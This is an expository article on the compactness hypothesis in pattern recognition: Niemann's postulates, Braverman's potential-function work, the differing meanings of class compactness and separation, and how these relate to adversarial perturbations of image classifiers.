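# Class compactness in pattern recognition and the challenge from adversarial perturbations

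## Patterns, features and the six postulates

In pattern recognition, the compactness hypothesis is the assumption that members of a class lie close together when a machine describes each one by a list of measurements. Handwritten sevens vary, but most differ less from other sevens than from ones, so a program with enough labelled examples of both can classify a new digit by finding the examples nearest to it. The hypothesis usually comes with two other assumptions, that different classes lie apart and that a small difference in the measurements does not change the class. Together, the three assumptions give the classical explanation of why a classifier trained on a limited sample can correctly classify inputs outside it. Adversarial perturbations, tiny changes to an input chosen to make a classifier err, appear to contradict these assumptions.

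In lecture slides from the University of Halle, Posch defines pattern recognition as the mathematical and technical side of perception. Its applications include reading the addresses on letters and identifying an olive oil's region of origin from its fatty acids. A "pattern" is the sensor's output, such as the brightness at each position in a black-and-white photograph or the signal over time in speech.

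### From a sensor reading to a point

Angelopoulou's *Key Concepts of Pattern Recognition*, a set of slides from the Friedrich-Alexander-Universität Erlangen-Nürnberg (FAU), uses coffee bean grading as an example. A colour camera photographs a bean. Preprocessing can then cut the bean out of its background, remove noise and normalise what is left. Next, a feature extractor computes a few numbers, such as the bean's size, its smoothness and the curvature of its crack, and a classifier uses them to assign the bean one of five grades. If the designer decides that weight matters too, the system also needs a scale.

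Each stage works on the output of the stage before. Engineers can therefore tune the stages more or less separately, but an early mistake affects every later stage. Posch, Williams and Möller warn in a related set of Halle slides that tuning each part on its own does not in general give the best overall system.

With only two features and two grades, the example is simple enough to draw. Suppose the extractor reports only size and smoothness, each on a scale from 0 to 10, and the only grades are "specialty", the best, and "off", the worst. A fairly large, smooth bean might come out as (7, 8). This ordered list of numbers is the bean's feature vector. It is also a point in the feature space, which here is a plane with size along one axis and smoothness along the other. With seven features, the space has seven dimensions and can't be drawn, but the arithmetic is the same.

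The raw pixel values of a photograph can also serve as features. A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels is then a single point in a space of 784 dimensions. This goes against the classical advice to keep the number of features low, which both Posch and Angelopoulou give their students. The assumptions below are about features that a designer has chosen because they help to tell the classes apart.

### Class regions and decision regions

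Suppose the expert graders call a bean "specialty" when its size and smoothness are both 6 or more, call it "off" when both are 4 or less, and give no grade to any other bean. These rules mark out two squares in opposite corners of the graph paper. The squares are the class regions, which are the sets of points that truly belong to each class, however a classifier labels them. A class region includes every point where a bean would earn the grade, even if no bean has occupied that point so far.

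The classifier has a training sample of graded beans but not the graders' rule. One of the simplest methods, which Posch and colleagues describe, represents each class by the average of its sample and gives a new bean the grade of the nearer average. If the specialty beans in the sample average (8, 8) and the off beans (2, 2), the method amounts to adding size and smoothness and calling the bean specialty if the sum exceeds 10. A classifier's decision region for a class is the set of points it assigns to that class. Here the decision regions are two triangles, and the diagonal between them, where the sum is exactly 10, is the decision boundary.

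Every specialty bean has a sum of at least 12 and every off bean a sum of at most 8, so this classifier never misgrades a bean. Its decision regions are still very different from the class regions. The two square class regions cover 32 per cent of the sheet, while the two triangular decision regions cover all of it. A bean at (10, 1), enormous and badly wrinkled, is graded specialty because its sum, 11, is more than 10, although the graders would have no grade for it. This is normal for classifiers, and Posch and colleagues note that nearest-neighbour methods, too, usually assign classes in parts of the feature space where neither the sample nor the problem has any patterns. A designer can add a rejection class for such inputs, but the basic methods do not include one.

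A different training sample would move the diagonal but not the squares. Any line through the gap between the squares would classify every real bean correctly, so we can infer little about the boundary's exact position from perfect accuracy on real beans. The classifier gets a real bean wrong only if its decision boundary cuts into a class region or if it has missed a class region altogether.

### Measuring the size of a change

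Talk of "near" and "small" needs a ruler, and there are several. Take an off bean at (3, 4) and a specialty bean at (6, 8). The difference between them is the vector (3, 4): three units of size, four of smoothness. The usual measures of such a difference δ are the Lp norms,

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

where the sum runs over the coordinates. With p = 1 the formula adds up the changes, as a taxi driver would count blocks in a city with a square street grid. With p = 2 it gives ordinary straight-line length, also known as Euclidean distance. As p grows without limit, the largest single change swamps the rest, and L∞ is simply that largest change. The literature also uses L0 for the number of coordinates that change at all. L0 does not come out of the formula and is not strictly a norm, since doubling a change ought to double its size and the count stays put, but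 the name has stuck.

A second change makes a useful comparison: one that adds five units of size and leaves smoothness alone.

| Change (size, smoothness) | L1 | L2 | L∞ | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 7 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| (5, 0) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The two changes are equally large under L2, but the first is larger under L1 and L0, and the second is larger under L∞. The differences between the norms are mild with two coordinates but grow with the dimension. If an image has 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and every pixel changes by 0.01, the change has an L∞ size of 0.01, an L2 size of 1, an L1 size of 100 and an L0 size of 10,000. Calling a change small therefore means little without specifying the norm. Whether any of these norms matches what people mean by similar is a further problem.

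### Niemann's six postulates

The best-known German list of the field's working assumptions comes from Heinrich Niemann. The academic CV on FAU's *Heinrich Niemann* page has him heading the university's Chair of Pattern Recognition from 1975 to 2005. His textbook *Klassifikation von Mustern* ("Classification of Patterns") appeared in 1983, and lecturers at Erlangen and Halle have gone on teaching its six postulates. In the version that Posch credits to the 1983 book, put into English and slightly shortened, they run:

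1. **Representative sample.** A representative sample of patterns from the problem at hand is available.
2. **Features.** A simple pattern has features that are characteristic of its membership in its class.
3. **Compactness.** The features of one class form a reasonably compact region, and the regions of different classes are separate.
4. **Decomposition.** A complex pattern has simpler parts that stand in definite relations to each other, and it is possible to take the pattern apart into them.
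5. **Structure.** Not every arrangement of parts occurs, and relatively few kinds of part are enough to represent a pattern.
6. **Similarity.** Two patterns are similar if their features, or their simpler parts, differ only slightly.

In this vocabulary, a pattern is simple if the user wants only a class name and the machine can classify it as a whole, as with a coffee bean. A circuit diagram is not simple, because its user wants to know which components it contains and how they connect.

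Postulates 4 and 5 apply to diagrams. FAU's *Lecture Notes in Pattern Recognition* illustrates them with a musical note sitting on a transistor. Both are real symbols, but no valid pattern combines them that way. *Statistical Pattern Recognition*, a 2000 review by Jain, Duin and Mao, describes the syntactic approach, a group of methods built on this idea. It treats patterns as sentences, their elementary parts as an alphabet, and the permitted arrangements as a grammar. The approach suits material with firm rules, such as electrocardiogram waveforms, but noise can make the parts hard to find, and the number of possibilities to check can grow very rapidly.

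Numerical classification, which assigns a feature vector to a class, relies on the other four postulates. Angelopoulou states that pattern recognition rests mostly on postulates 1, 2, 3 and 6, and computer vision mostly on 1, 4, 5 and 6. By "computer vision" she means the analysis of scenes into parts, so today's image classifiers, which assign a label to a whole picture, fall under pattern recognition in this division. The requirements of the four postulates are easiest to see in the cases they exclude.

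**Postulate 1** rules out unrepresentative samples. Suppose the specialty beans in the training sample all come from one excellent harvest and average (9.5, 9.5), while the off beans are borderline cases that average (3.5, 3.5). The nearest-average rule now puts its boundary where size and smoothness add up to 13. A specialty bean at (6, 6) falls on the wrong side, as does the rest of that corner of the specialty square, about 3 per cent of its area. Neither the beans nor the graders' standard has changed. Posch comments that representativeness is important but hard to achieve, and hard even to judge. Samples also tend to be too small, because collecting them takes effort.

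**Postulate 2** excludes features that fail to capture what distinguishes the classes. Angelopoulou's example is the letters O and Q. If the features don't capture the small stroke at the bottom of the Q, no classifier can tell the two apart. The website 37steps states the same idea as a rule for designers: any real difference that may matter to human judgements of similarity should also make a difference in the representation.

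Posch defines classes as disjoint sets of *patterns*, so by definition no bean belongs to two grades. Whether the class regions in feature space are also disjoint depends on the features, because feature extraction discards information. If the graders had also marked down beans for mould, a mouldy bean and a sound one could have different grades but both map to (7, 8), and the class regions would then overlap.

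**Postulate 3** is central to the scheme. The numerical classifier comes last in Niemann's system and assumes that the features satisfy this postulate. Posch's German version is "Die Merkmale für Muster einer Klasse bilden einen einigermaßen kompakten Bereich" ("The features for patterns of one class form a reasonably compact region"). Angelopoulou's English version drops the hedge *einigermaßen*, which means "reasonably" or "more or less". The Erlangen courses explain the postulate using two distances. The intra-class distance, between members of the same class, should be low, and the inter-class distance, between members of different classes, should be high.

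It is unclear exactly what the postulate excludes. The FAU notes show six scatter plots of two classes. A straight line separates the classes in the easiest plots, and a curve separates them in another. In others, the classes are intermixed or wound into more complicated shapes. The lecturer accepts all of these and rejects only the last plot, where the samples of both classes look like draws from a single distribution. But a class made up of several patches scattered among the patches of another class does not have a low intra-class distance, and some of its members lie closer to the other class than to most of their own. The lecture therefore states a strict condition but applies a much weaker one, roughly that some boundary can separate the classes.

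**Postulate 6** excludes problems in which a slight difference in the features completely changes the meaning. In Angelopoulou's wording, two patterns are similar if a "properly chosen" distance measure between them is small, which leaves the designer the hard task of choosing the measure. The postulate links small differences to similarity, not to class membership, so postulate 3 is also needed to reach the working rule that a new bean very close to a known specialty bean is probably a specialty bean as well.

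### Conditions for applying a method

The Erlangen lecturers have described the status of the six postulates differently over time. FAU's *Pattern Recognition (PR)*, a lecture recorded in October 2012, introduces them as basic assumptions that underlie all classifiers. The later lecture notes more modestly present them as a way for an engineer to judge when a pattern recognition system is a good idea, and add that if the postulates apply to the problem, the methods do too.

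The modest version is more defensible because problems for which the postulates fail are easy to construct. For example, strings of eight zeros and ones can be divided into two classes by whether the number of ones is even or odd. Changing any single digit changes the class, so the nearest neighbours of every string all belong to the other class. A nearest-neighbour classifier given 255 of the 256 possible strings as its sample will therefore always misclassify the remaining one. The classes are well defined and the sample is almost complete, but neither class is compact in these coordinates.

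We can repair the failure in this example by replacing the eight digits with one feature, the remainder when the number of ones is divided by two. Each class then shrinks to a single point. Compactness therefore depends on the choice of features and distance as well as on the problem. Working engineers treat it that way. Jain and colleagues describe compact and disjoint regions as the goal of choosing features, not as an assumption. The lecturer of 2012 tells his students that if members of one class come out far apart and members of different classes close together, "then you did something wrong". The notes advise looking for other features when a scatter plot looks hopeless, and acknowledge that the problem may have no solution.

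The postulates therefore hold or fail case by case. They cannot be proved like theorems, and a single counterexample would not overturn them as it would a law of nature. The usual evidence that they hold in a given case is that a trained classifier does well on new data.

Modern image classifiers pass that test, correctly labelling the great majority of new, unaltered photographs in their standard benchmarks. Yet for many of these photographs, a change to the pixels too slight for a person to notice can switch the label to a wrong class. This is hard to explain if the members of each class lie close together, far from every other class, and a small distance means the same class. Either one of the postulates is false of photographs, or a classifier can succeed on photographs without its decision regions following the class regions the postulates describe.

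## What it means for a class to be compact

Whether photographs break the compactness postulate depends on what "compact" means. Niemann's phrase "reasonably compact region" did not settle its meaning. By 1983 people had been using the word for two decades in several different senses.

### Braverman's experiments

The hypothesis goes back to Emmanuel Braverman, a Moscow researcher who in 1962 published experiments on teaching a computer to recognise visual patterns. Aizerman (1963), in *Automatic control learning systems*, valued it because it allowed a mathematical description of learning that was not tied to one machine or one type of pattern. It also suggested algorithms, and two of them, one using random planes and the other "potential surfaces", gave good results on a general-purpose computer.

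An image can be represented as a grid of cells, each black or white. With 49 cells, the image is a list of 49 zeros and ones, which corresponds to one corner of a 49-dimensional cube. Two images are neighbours if they differ in a single cell. A boundary point of a class is a member with at least one neighbour outside the class, and all other members are inner points.

Braverman's definition of a compact class usually has three requirements. The class has few boundary points compared with its total number of points. A smooth path through members of the class can join any two inner points. Almost every inner point has a fairly large neighbourhood that contains only members. The odd and even strings of the previous section fail all three requirements, because changing any one digit moves a string out of its class.

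In many dimensions, it is hard for a large class to have few boundary points. If a class contains half of all 49-cell images, its boundary is smallest when it consists of every image with at most 24 black cells, and even then about 22 per cent of its members are boundary points. The Soviet mathematicians Aslanyan, Karakhanyan and Torosyan pursued this line of work in *On the compactness of subsets of vertices of the n-dimensional unit cube* (1978). In *The number and cardinalities of components of solutions*, Torosyan later found that if sets with the smallest possible boundary are large enough, nearly all their points lie in a single connected piece as the dimension grows. For these sets, having few boundary points therefore almost guarantees the connecting paths as well.

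Braverman and Arkadev set out the approach in a book published in Russian in 1964 and a few years later in English as *Computers and Pattern Recognition*. An early Russian survey, Sochivko's *Распознавание образов при помощи вычислительных машин* ("Pattern Recognition by Computer"), credits Braverman with the hypothesis and puts the word "compact" in quotation marks. It describes algorithms that assume the hypothesis and separate each class from the others with hyperplanes, flat surfaces that divide a higher-dimensional space as a straight line divides a plane. Sochivko warns that a class need not be convex or confined to one region, but assumes convex, smooth, non-overlapping classes to simplify the exposition.

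### The potential function method

The potential surfaces work like electric charges. Each training example raises the potential around it, and the effect fades with distance. A common choice for the potential at x due to an example at y is

$$K(x,y) = e^{-a\|x-y\|_2^2},$$

where a larger *a* makes the effect fade faster. To classify a new point, the machine adds up the potentials from the examples of class A, subtracts those from class B, and looks at the sign of the result. The link with compactness is direct. If the members of a class lie close together, the hills around the examples merge into a plateau that also covers members the machine has never seen.

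The method does not need the class to form a single plateau, though. In the exclusive-or pattern, class A has examples at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and class B at (0, 1) and (1, 0). At a point (u, v), the difference between the two potentials factorises into

$$f(u,v) = \left(e^{-au^2} - e^{-a(1-u)^2}\right)\left(e^{-av^2} - e^{-a(1-v)^2}\right).$$

The first bracket is positive when u is below ½ and negative when u is above it, and the second does the same for v. So the machine outputs A exactly when u and v are on the same side of ½. Four examples are enough to divide the plane into the correct quarters for any value of *a*.

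Two years after the first experiments, Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoèr (1964) proved in *Theoretical foundation of potential functions method in pattern recognition* that the training procedure converges in a finite number of steps. In the simplest version, the machine goes through the examples in turn and changes its function only after a mistake, by adding the potential of a misclassified A or subtracting that of a misclassified B. The proof assumes, roughly, that some function of a suitable form separates the classes, which is no longer a condition on the shape of each class.

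A change of coordinates explains why the proof works. A potential such as K equals an inner product (the sum of coordinate-by-coordinate products) in another space, often with far more dimensions, where a curved boundary becomes flat. For the exclusive-or pattern, a single new coordinate, (u − ½)(v − ½), would be enough to separate the classes, because it is +¼ for both A examples and −¼ for both B examples. Mottl, Seredin and Krasotkina call this the rectifying space in *Compactness Hypothesis, Potential Functions, and Rectifying Linear Space in Machine Learning* and present it as the result of Braverman's other two ideas. Support vector machines, which became popular in the 1990s, use the same construction.

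Robert Duin of Delft University of Technology writes on 37steps that Western textbook writers almost entirely neglected the original hypothesis, although Niemann's postulates are a clear exception. Duin revived the subject in *Compactness and Complexity of Pattern Recognition Problems* (1999), a paper for a Brussels symposium, but defined compactness differently from Braverman.

### Five meanings and four hard cases

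At least five properties now go by the name of compactness. They are easy to confuse on a pair of round, well-separated clouds of points, which have all five. Four less convenient cases pull them apart:

- **Two interleaved spirals.** Each class is a spiral in the plane that makes three turns while its radius grows from 1 to 7. The other spiral runs midway between its turns, a little under one unit away.
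- **The exclusive-or pattern.** Each class consists of two small patches, at opposite corners of a square.
- **Two concentric spheres.** One class is the surface of a sphere of radius 1, and the other the surface of a sphere of radius 2 with the same centre.
- **Several clusters.** Each class consists of ten tight clusters scattered among those of the other class.

In mathematics, a set in a space with finitely many coordinates is compact if it is closed, meaning it includes its own edge, and bounded, meaning it fits inside some finite box. Physics Forums' *Compact* gives an interval, a rectangle and any finite set of points as examples.

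If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, every image of a given size, such as 28 by 28 pixels, lies in a cube of side 1, so every class of such images is bounded. Cameras also record only a limited number of brightness levels, commonly 256, so the number of possible images is finite and every class is compact in the mathematical sense. This would be true even if one labelled each possible image by tossing a coin, although one could then learn nothing from a sample about the images outside it.

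In *The Science of Pattern Recognition*, Duin and Pękalska clearly use "compact" to mean something stronger than closed and bounded, because their objections to two theoretical results would not make sense otherwise. The first result is the No Free Lunch theorem, which states that all classifiers do equally well when averaged over every possible classification problem. Duin and Pękalska object that this average violates the compactness assumption because it includes coin-toss labellings. They object similarly to the general error bounds of statistical learning theory, which cover labellings that no practical problem would produce.

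The mathematical property is still useful in proofs. In *Машины, обучающиеся распознаванию образов. I* ("Machines That Learn to Recognise Patterns"), an early paper on perceptrons that a St Petersburg journal reprinted in 2021, Yakubovich assumes that every class is compact. Two compact sets that do not meet have a gap of positive width between them. If they are also convex, a plane placed in the gap can move slightly without touching either. Yakubovich shows how this can fail without compactness, using the region above the curve y = 1/x, for positive x, and its mirror image below the horizontal axis. The axis separates the two regions, but they get ever closer together as x grows, so tilting the line even slightly makes it cut into one of them. Images in a finite cube cannot extend to infinity like this, but the theorem gives no minimum width for the gap, which for digital images might be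 a single brightness level in a single pixel.

#### Small spread

The Erlangen lecturers' low intra-class distance suggests a different property, a small spread around a centre. One way to define it is to require that the typical distance from a member to its class average be small compared with the distance between the class averages. All four hard cases fail this requirement. The typical point on a spiral is about 5 units from its class average, while the two averages are 1.3 units apart. For the spheres and the exclusive-or pattern, the two averages coincide.

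The exclusive-or arrangement also occurs in images. In *The Problem of Pattern Recognition*, a translation of a 1962 Russian paper, Varshavskiy and Sokolovskiy (1967) drew four simple figures on a grid of 49 cells and put two in each class. The midpoint between the two images was the same for both classes, so the classes had the same average. No hyperplane can separate such classes, and the nearest-average rule cannot distinguish them.

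#### Connectedness

A class is connected if any two of its members can be joined by an unbroken path of members. A looser definition allows a few separate pieces. The spirals and the spheres are connected, the exclusive-or classes have two pieces each, and the clustered classes have ten.

Yakubovich gives an example from speech. A vowel "O" is still an "O" when it is louder or softer, and two people saying "O" together still produce an "O", so a gradual cross-fade from one person's "O" to another's never leaves the class. Such a class is convex, which means that the straight line between any two members stays inside it. Photographs of cats do not form a convex class. The midpoint of a cross-fade between two of them is a double exposure rather than a picture of a third cat, so if a path of cat pictures joins the two, it has to bend.

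#### Dense sampling

Duin's own definition on 37steps is that a class is compact if randomly drawn examples of it come arbitrarily close to any given member as the training set grows. More formally, for every member x and every distance ε above zero, the probability that at least one of n examples lies within ε of x approaches 1 as n increases. Duin notes that this is not the set-theoretic definition. A bell-shaped distribution is not compact in the set-theoretic sense because it is unbounded, but it meets Duin's definition because a growing sample comes arbitrarily close to each of its points.

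Taken literally, this condition is nearly as easy to satisfy as the mathematical one. It holds at every point whose surroundings have positive probability, however small. Even the coin-toss classes meet it, because a sample that grows without limit eventually contains every possible image. Duin and Pękalska similarly argue that nearest-neighbour classification succeeds in the limit by storing practically all the cases, without generalising.

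It is useful to count how many examples a class needs for every point in it to have one close enough. On each spiral, 76 evenly spaced examples put one within half a unit of every point, which is closer than any part of the other spiral. If the ten clusters are equally common, it takes an average of about 29 random examples to get at least one from each. For the same half-unit coverage, the smaller sphere needs at least 16 examples in three dimensions and more than 10³¹ in 100 dimensions.

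A sparse sample can cause serious errors in high dimensions. Suppose the sample contains a thousand random points from each of the 100-dimensional spheres. A new point on the outer sphere is typically about 2.8 units from another outer point but only 2.2 from an inner one, so a nearest-neighbour classifier will assign almost every outer point to the inner sphere. It fails even though both classes are connected, closed, bounded and a full unit apart.

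#### Small volume

The last meaning is that the class takes up a small share of the feature space. Exact spirals have no area and exact spherical surfaces have no volume, so they easily meet this definition, as do the small patches and tight clusters. Some later theorems about adversarial perturbations concern distributions like this. But small volume does not imply closeness. A tightly wound spiral can pass within a hundredth of a unit of every point on a sheet of paper and still have zero area.

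| Case | Closed and bounded | Small spread | Connected | Densely sampled | Small volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two spirals | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, with about 76 examples each | Yes |
| Exclusive-or | Yes | No | No, two pieces each | Yes, with a few examples per patch | Yes |
| Concentric spheres | Yes | No | Yes | Feasible in 3 dimensions, not in 100 | Yes |
| Several clusters | Yes | No | No, ten pieces each | Yes, once every cluster has examples | Yes |

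Small spread is too strict a condition for learning, since it rules out problems that can be learned from a few dozen examples. Being closed and bounded is too weak a condition. Connectedness separates the cases, but not by difficulty, since the ten disconnected clusters are far easier to learn than the connected spheres in 100 dimensions.

A better candidate is a weakened form of Braverman's rich neighbourhoods. The original form does not suit thin curves and surfaces, because any neighbourhood of a point on a spiral includes points off the spiral. The weakened form requires only that the neighbourhood contain no members of *other* classes and be wide enough for a realistic sample to put an example inside it. The spirals, patches and clusters meet this condition, while the spheres in 100 dimensions and the coin-toss images do not. The condition depends as much on the distance to other classes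 and the size of the sample as on the shape of the class itself.

*Perceptron Architecture Ensuring Pattern Description Compactness* (Jakovlevs, 2009) also revises the compactness hypothesis. Jakovlevs considers the usual wording, "close" within a class and "well separable" between classes, too general, and replaces "well separable" with "linearly separable". Because the classes in the exclusive-or problem are not linearly separable in the raw input, the revised hypothesis must apply to the features a network computes instead. For a perceptron (an early trainable network) with a random first layer and as many middle units as training patterns, separation depends on whether a random matrix of zeros and ones is invertible. In simulations, between 66 and 74 per cent of such matrices were invertible with 10 units, and virtually all were with 30.

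The result is correct, but an invertible table lets the perceptron fit any labelling of its training patterns, even a random one. Linear separation of a sample therefore cannot be what makes new inputs predictable.

### From real objects to regions

Duin's explanation of why classes should be compact starts with the objects themselves. A slight change to a chair does not turn it into a table, and in most applications a minor modification leaves an object in its class. Suppose the representation, the step from object to feature vector, is also continuous, so that a small enough change in the object makes only a small change in the vector. If one chair can be gradually altered into another while remaining a chair, its feature vector then follows an unbroken path inside the class region. If some chairs cannot be connected this way, the region has several pieces, but Duin expects their number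 to be finite in many problems, and often just one.

Duin concludes from this that a large training set will contain objects only slightly different from a new one, so at least a nearest-neighbour classifier will do well. His conclusion requires that the probability densities "behave sufficiently well". The spheres show that this condition assumes a lot, because continuity does not limit the number of examples required.

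The argument also does not show that classes stay apart. A representation that maps every object to the same point is continuous, and its class regions are as compact as possible. The mouldy and the sound coffee bean that shared a feature vector were a milder case. To prevent this, Duin proposes a "true representation" in another post on 37steps, in which similar objects have close representations and close representations come only from similar objects. Different classes then cannot overlap if the labels are unambiguous.

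Chairs pose a difficulty too, because a chair whose backrest is sawn down a millimetre at a time eventually becomes a stool. If every chair and every stool had some margin, however small, within which its class could not change, no gradual series could lead directly from one class to the other. The series must include objects that are neither, or objects whose class the slightest change can alter. The coffee graders of the previous section avoided this problem by leaving the beans between their two grades ungraded. Duin's premise is safest for classes separated by such a gap, and weakest where people have divided a continuous range into classes.

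Calling a change "slight" also requires a way to measure change, which the objects alone do not determine. Duin and Pękalska illustrate the problem with Watanabe's Ugly Duckling theorem. Two yes-or-no properties allow four kinds of object. Logical combinations of the properties define 16 possible descriptions, and any two different kinds of object share exactly four of them. By this count, every pair is equally similar, however many properties there are. The compactness hypothesis cannot help until someone chooses a metric that gives some differences more weight than others.

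Even with a metric, a continuous representation can be very steep. Suppose a camera that records 28 by 28 pixels photographs black and white stripes, each exactly one pixel wide. As the stripes slide sideways, each pixel passes smoothly through the greys, so the representation is continuous. But a shift of one stripe's width turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. The image has then moved 28 units in Euclidean distance, the maximum for two images of that size, though a person would say it shows the same stripes.

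## Separation between classes

The spirals and spheres showed that a class can be easy or hard to learn depending on how close the other classes are. Separation, like compactness, has several definitions. Three common ones are the distance between the class averages relative to the spread within each class, the distance from a straight boundary to the nearest members on either side, and the distance between the closest members of different classes.

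### Three measures on six coffee beans

Suppose the graders' sample contains three off beans, with size and smoothness (0, 0), (2, 4) and (4, 2), and three specialty beans, at (6, 6), (8, 10) and (10, 8).

The first measure is the Fisher criterion. For a single feature, Duin and Pękalska (2005), in *Domain based classification*, write it as

$$J = \frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2},$$

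where the μs are the class averages and the σ²s are the variances, the average squared distances from those averages. For size alone, the averages are 2 and 8 and both variances are 8/3, so J is 6.75. Smoothness gives the same value. Adding the two scores together makes a better feature. The sums are 0, 6 and 6 for the off beans and 12, 18 and 18 for the specialty beans, which gives averages of 4 and 16, variances of 8, and J = 144/16 = 9. No other weighted sum of size and smoothness gives a higher value for these beans.

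The second measure, the margin, is the distance from a separating line to the nearest example. A point x lies at a distance |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂ from the line w·x + b = 0. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) proves that this is also the length of the smallest Euclidean change that moves the point onto the line. The nearest-average rule puts the line where the coordinates sum to 10, which is 1.41 units from the nearest example, the specialty bean at (6, 6). Moving the line to a sum of 9 increases the margin to 2.12, the maximum for this sample. Support vector machines are designed to find this maximum-margin line.

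The third measure is r-separation. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) defines data as r-separated if any two points of different classes are at least 2r apart in a stated metric. The closest beans of different classes, (2, 4) and (6, 6), are 4.47 units apart in Euclidean distance, so the largest possible r is 2.24. Under L∞ they are 4 apart and r is 2. The Euclidean r is slightly larger than the margin because a straight boundary between the classes has to clear the whole edge between (2, 4) and (4, 2), including the point (3, 3), where the sample has no bean.

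We now add a seventh bean, an off bean at (4, 4). The last column of the table shows what happens if the sample also contains a thousand copies of each of the original six.

| Measure | Six beans | Plus one at (4, 4) | A thousand copies of the six, plus one at (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher ratio of the sum | 9 | 7.1 | 9.0 |
| Fisher ratio using ranges | 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Largest margin (L2) | 2.12 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
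| Largest r (L2) | 2.24 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Largest r (L∞) | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The ordinary Fisher ratio is computed from averages and standard deviations, so a single bean near the other class hardly affects it in a large sample. The margin and r depend only on the closest beans. The second row shows a version of the Fisher ratio that Duin and Pękalska propose for samples that do not reflect how common each kind of object is. It replaces each average with the midpoint of the class and each standard deviation with the range, so adding copies of a bean does not change the result.

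The measures disagree more sharply on the exclusive-or pattern. The class averages coincide, so the Fisher ratio is zero for every weighted sum of the coordinates, and there is no margin because no line separates the classes. But with one example at each corner of a unit square, the closest examples of different classes are one unit apart, and r is ½.

Even so, the spread of the classes seems to matter for robustness. In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) trained the same type of network on three sets of images with eleven classes each, then attacked it with a fast, simple method. In one set, the classes were photo-editing styles applied to the same pictures, so images often differed more within a class than between classes. Another set used ordinary categories of photographs. The third consisted of random noise, with each class confined to its own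 band of brightness. The ratio of inter-class to intra-class distance was lowest for the styles, higher for the photographs and highest for the noise, and robustness followed the same order. The three tasks differ in many other ways, so this ranking is weak evidence by itself. In a better-controlled test using only the noise images, robustness fell as the bands overlapped more.

### Overlapping classes

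Two classes overlap if the same point in feature space can belong to either. The smallest distance between them is then zero, so they are not r-separated for any positive r.

Duin and Pękalska write in *Structural Inference of Sensor-Based Measurements* that classes overlap mainly because features leave out information about the object. Colour, length and weight are not enough to reconstruct a piece of fruit, and two different kinds of fruit may share all three values. The mouldy and the sound coffee bean at (7, 8) overlapped for the same reason. If nine in ten beans at that point are sound, the best possible classifier labels every bean there as sound and is wrong about one in ten.

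That choice depends on which class is more common at each shared point, so the training sample must contain the classes in the same proportions as the data the classifier will be used on. Duin and Pękalska consider this a heavy demand, since handwriting changes over time and geological data differ between regions. Measuring more features reduces the overlap but requires more examples.

They suggest comparing whole objects instead. Classes cannot overlap if the distance between two objects is zero only when they are identical and if identical objects always have the same class. The second condition sometimes fails, as in their example of a handwritten 7 that is identical to a handwritten 1. A better representation of the ink cannot remove this ambiguity because it is in the object itself.

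Raw pixels are a complete representation of a digital picture but a reduced representation of the animal photographed. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, frogs and ships. Andrej Karpathy labelled 400 of its images by hand for the blog post *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10* and got about 94 per cent right, blaming his errors on images that were unfair to the viewer. The photographed animal was presumably a cat or a dog and not something in between, so the doubt comes from the small picture.

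But human error overstates the overlap. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best classifiers now get almost 100 per cent of the unaltered test images right. Most of the images that puzzled Karpathy must therefore contain enough information to identify the class.

### Distances between labelled images

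Yang and colleagues measured separation directly on four data sets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs grouped into nine classes). For every training and test image, they searched exhaustively for the closest training image with a different label. The distances are L∞, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1, and ε is the perturbation size they took as typical for each data set.

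| Data set | Training images | ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Largest r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 73,257 | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 257,748 | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

The CIFAR-10 figure means any two training images with different labels differ by at least 0.212, or 54 of the 255 brightness steps, in at least one colour value of one pixel. If an attacker can change each image by up to ε, the altered versions of two images can coincide unless the originals are more than 2ε apart. All four data sets meet this condition. SVHN meets it by the smallest margin, with an r only one and a half times ε.

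Two of the data sets are r-separated only after some images are removed. In SVHN, the researchers removed three of the 73,257 training images: two copies of one picture, labelled as a one and as a five, and a very noisy image. In Restricted ImageNet, they ignored three pictures that each appeared once as a cat and once as a dog, along with two very noisy images. With the duplicates left in, the smallest distance between classes is zero in both data sets. Leaving out a few images with conflicting labels is reasonable, but r-separation depends on the closest pair of images from different classes, so a single such duplicate is enough to reverse the result.

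### A robust classifier for separated classes

Yang and colleagues also proved that if the classes are r-separated, some classifier is right about every point of every class and keeps the same answer for all changes of size up to r. The construction is simple. For each class i, let

$$f_i(x) = \frac{1}{r}\,\mathrm{dist}(x, \text{class } i),$$

where the distance is to the nearest member of the class, and assign x to the class with the smallest value.

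The proof starts with a point x in class y. Its distance to its own class is zero, so f_y(x) = 0. Every other class is at least 2r away, so every other f_j(x) is at least 2. If x moves by less than r, the triangle inequality ensures that its distance to any set changes by less than r, so each f changes by less than 1. Then f_y is still below 1 and every other f_j is still above 1, so the answer doesn't change. A move of exactly r can produce a tie if x lands halfway between two points of different classes that are exactly 2r apart.

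The functions in the proof also have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r, meaning that their outputs for any two inputs differ by at most 1/r times the distance between those inputs. Widely separated classes therefore permit a classifier whose scores change slowly as the input changes.

If the closest two points from different classes are exactly 2r apart, no classifier can guarantee a radius larger than r at every point. Balls of any larger radius around those two points intersect, and a classifier would have to give both labels to the inputs they share. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) uses this argument to bound the radius within which a network can robustly memorise a finite data set.

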